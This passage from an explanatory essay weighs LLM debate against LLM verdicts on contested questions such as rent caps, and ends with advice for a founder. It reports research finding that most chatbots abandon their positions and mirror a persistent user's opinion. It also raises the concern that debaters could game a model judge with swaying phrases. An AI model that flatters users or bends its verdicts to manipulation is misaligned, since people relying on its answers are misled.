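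The stability may also come partly from the models seeing what they had already written. With its reasoning switched off and only the question as input, Qwen gave its chosen answer an average probability of 46 percent. Once that answer was in the conversation, the probability was 93 percent. The founder would learn more about how firm a model's opinion is by asking the question in several new chats than by watching it defend one answer.

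#### A persistent user has more effect

Models seem to give way much more when the arguments come from a user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 chatbots on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with another model playing the user. The chatbots mirrored the user's opinion at a median rate of 50 percent under direct questioning and 79 percent when the user kept arguing. Most of the chatbots that had seemed to hold a position abandoned it.

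A model supplied the arguments in both experiments, so the results may differ because the chatbot thought it was answering a user in one and a fellow debater in the other. Persistence could also matter, because Qian's secret opponent had only one turn to object. The language, topics and scoring differed too, so nobody can yet say which of these explains the difference in results.

#### Groups that start out agreeing

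Erica Coppolillo, Giuseppe Manco and Luca Maria Aiello simulated echo chambers, in which models were assigned the same view on a polarising topic and discussed it over several turns. A summary by their research group, NERDS (2026), reports that the models drifted away from that view, often towards liberal positions. Standard tests that question one model at a time didn't detect this bias.

This doesn't contradict Qian's results, because Qian's models debated opinions they had chosen themselves. A model with an assigned view may drift back towards the answer it would normally give. But if that were the whole explanation, single-model tests should have shown the same leaning, so the conversation probably contributes too. Even if each model scores well on even-handedness, a group of them may not be balanced. Anyone who uses a group on political questions should test the whole group, starting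 it from each side in turn.

### What both cases do for a reader

Debate might still be useful if it gets people to consider views they would otherwise ignore. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with eye tracking in *Argumentative Experience*. Some participants read about controversial topics in a debate between several AI characters, and others used a search system that retrieved material for two opposing positions. The debate didn't significantly increase the attention people paid to opposing views, and it didn't move them away from their existing beliefs. It did offer some protection against bias from people's own thinking habits. These results come from the September 2025 revision, for which Shi and colleagues completely reanalysed their data.

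Both groups could read opposing views, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting them. It suggests that debate adds little to a plain two-sided search, but it can't show whether seeing both sides is better than seeing one.

A debate on these questions also hasn't failed if readers keep their beliefs. Debate made people more accurate about the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues tested, but those claims had answers, and the debaters relied mostly on evidence. Someone who reads the cases for and against rent caps and still puts current tenants first hasn't made a mistake.

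A chatbot that answers one question at a time may reinforce people's views more than web search does. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) found that people using conversational search asked more questions that would confirm their existing views than those using ordinary web search, even though the designers meant the system to be neutral. An even-handed model can't prevent this by itself, because the user chooses the questions. Showing both cases at the start at least exposes users to an opposing view they would never have asked for.

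### Let a model judge people's debates

In July 2026, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different arrangement in *LLM-judged policy debates*, in which people debate and a model judges. He argues that popular opinion on many policies conflicts with details that experts know, and that experts who say so are accused of political bias. Models usually repeat the popular view when asked about a policy. But they also contain most of the details, and can recognise the conflict when someone points it out.

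1. Two people agree to debate a policy claim and choose a model to judge it.
2. Both debaters and the model publish an initial position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
3. Each debater submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words, citing experts, by a deadline such as the end of the day.
4. The model responds with its own analysis and an updated position.
5. The debaters and the model repeat this twice more, and the model's last position is the verdict.

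Hanson expects three rounds to be enough to make the model address the conflict between its first answer and what experts know. The verdict should then depend more on how that knowledge bears on the claim.

One reader objected that models are too easy to manipulate, so debaters would end up searching for phrases that sway the judge regardless of merit. The finding that persistent users can talk most chatbots out of their positions gives this objection some support. Hanson's debaters would also read the judge's reasoning after each round and could tailor their next arguments to it. An opponent could expose some of these tricks, but probably not all.

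Another reader rejected Hanson's claim that people are much less likely to accuse models of political bias. The reader argued that people on all sides already do, and that nobody can refute the charge because nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict. The reader also thought that bias enters training through both the internet text and the filters that companies add. The losing side could also object to the choice of judge, which Radharapu found can matter far more than the choice of debaters.

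To address the problem of values, Hanson suggests that the debaters could agree beforehand on a framework, such as economic efficiency, and give it to the model. The question then changes from whether the city should cap rents to whether a cap would be efficient, and evidence can do much more to answer the second question. But supporters of a cap may care more about protecting tenants than about efficiency, and for them the choice of framework could decide the debate before it starts.

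The organisers could reduce the other problems by giving the same transcript to judges from several companies. If their scores for a rent cap are 30, 55 and 80, the audience can see how much the verdict depends on the judge. Scores of 62, 65 and 66 would be more reassuring, although the judges could still share a bias.

### Both cases or a verdict?

A verdict is quick to read and easy to act on, but on a question like rent caps, the reader may not notice that the model has chosen whose interests matter more. The harm from a slanted verdict also depends on how many people ask. A founder who follows one bears most of the harm herself, but if millions of voters ask the same model about an election, even a slight lean could change who wins.

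Showing both cases leaves the choice of values to the reader, but it takes longer and is the wrong approach for parts of the question that have an answer. If one side claims that a rent cap in another city doubled the number of new flats and the records show a fall, the reader needs to know that the claim is false. Persuasive arguments on both sides would make it look uncertain.

Most real disputes contain both kinds of question, so the founder should split hers before she asks for any verdict. She can have a model list every point where the two cases disagree and mark each as a fact, a forecast or a preference. She looks up the facts. For forecasts, such as how many customers she would lose by moving upmarket, she asks several models for a probability and keeps the full range of their answers. For preferences, she reads both cases and asks for conditional verdicts instead of a winner, such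 as "If steady income matters most to you, stay with smaller customers, but if you want the company to grow as fast as possible, move upmarket."

She can also run a small version of Stray's survey. If one colleague wants to move upmarket and another wants to stay, she shows each the case for their own side and asks whether it is the case they would have made. If one says yes and the other lists two missing arguments, she should add them before she decides.
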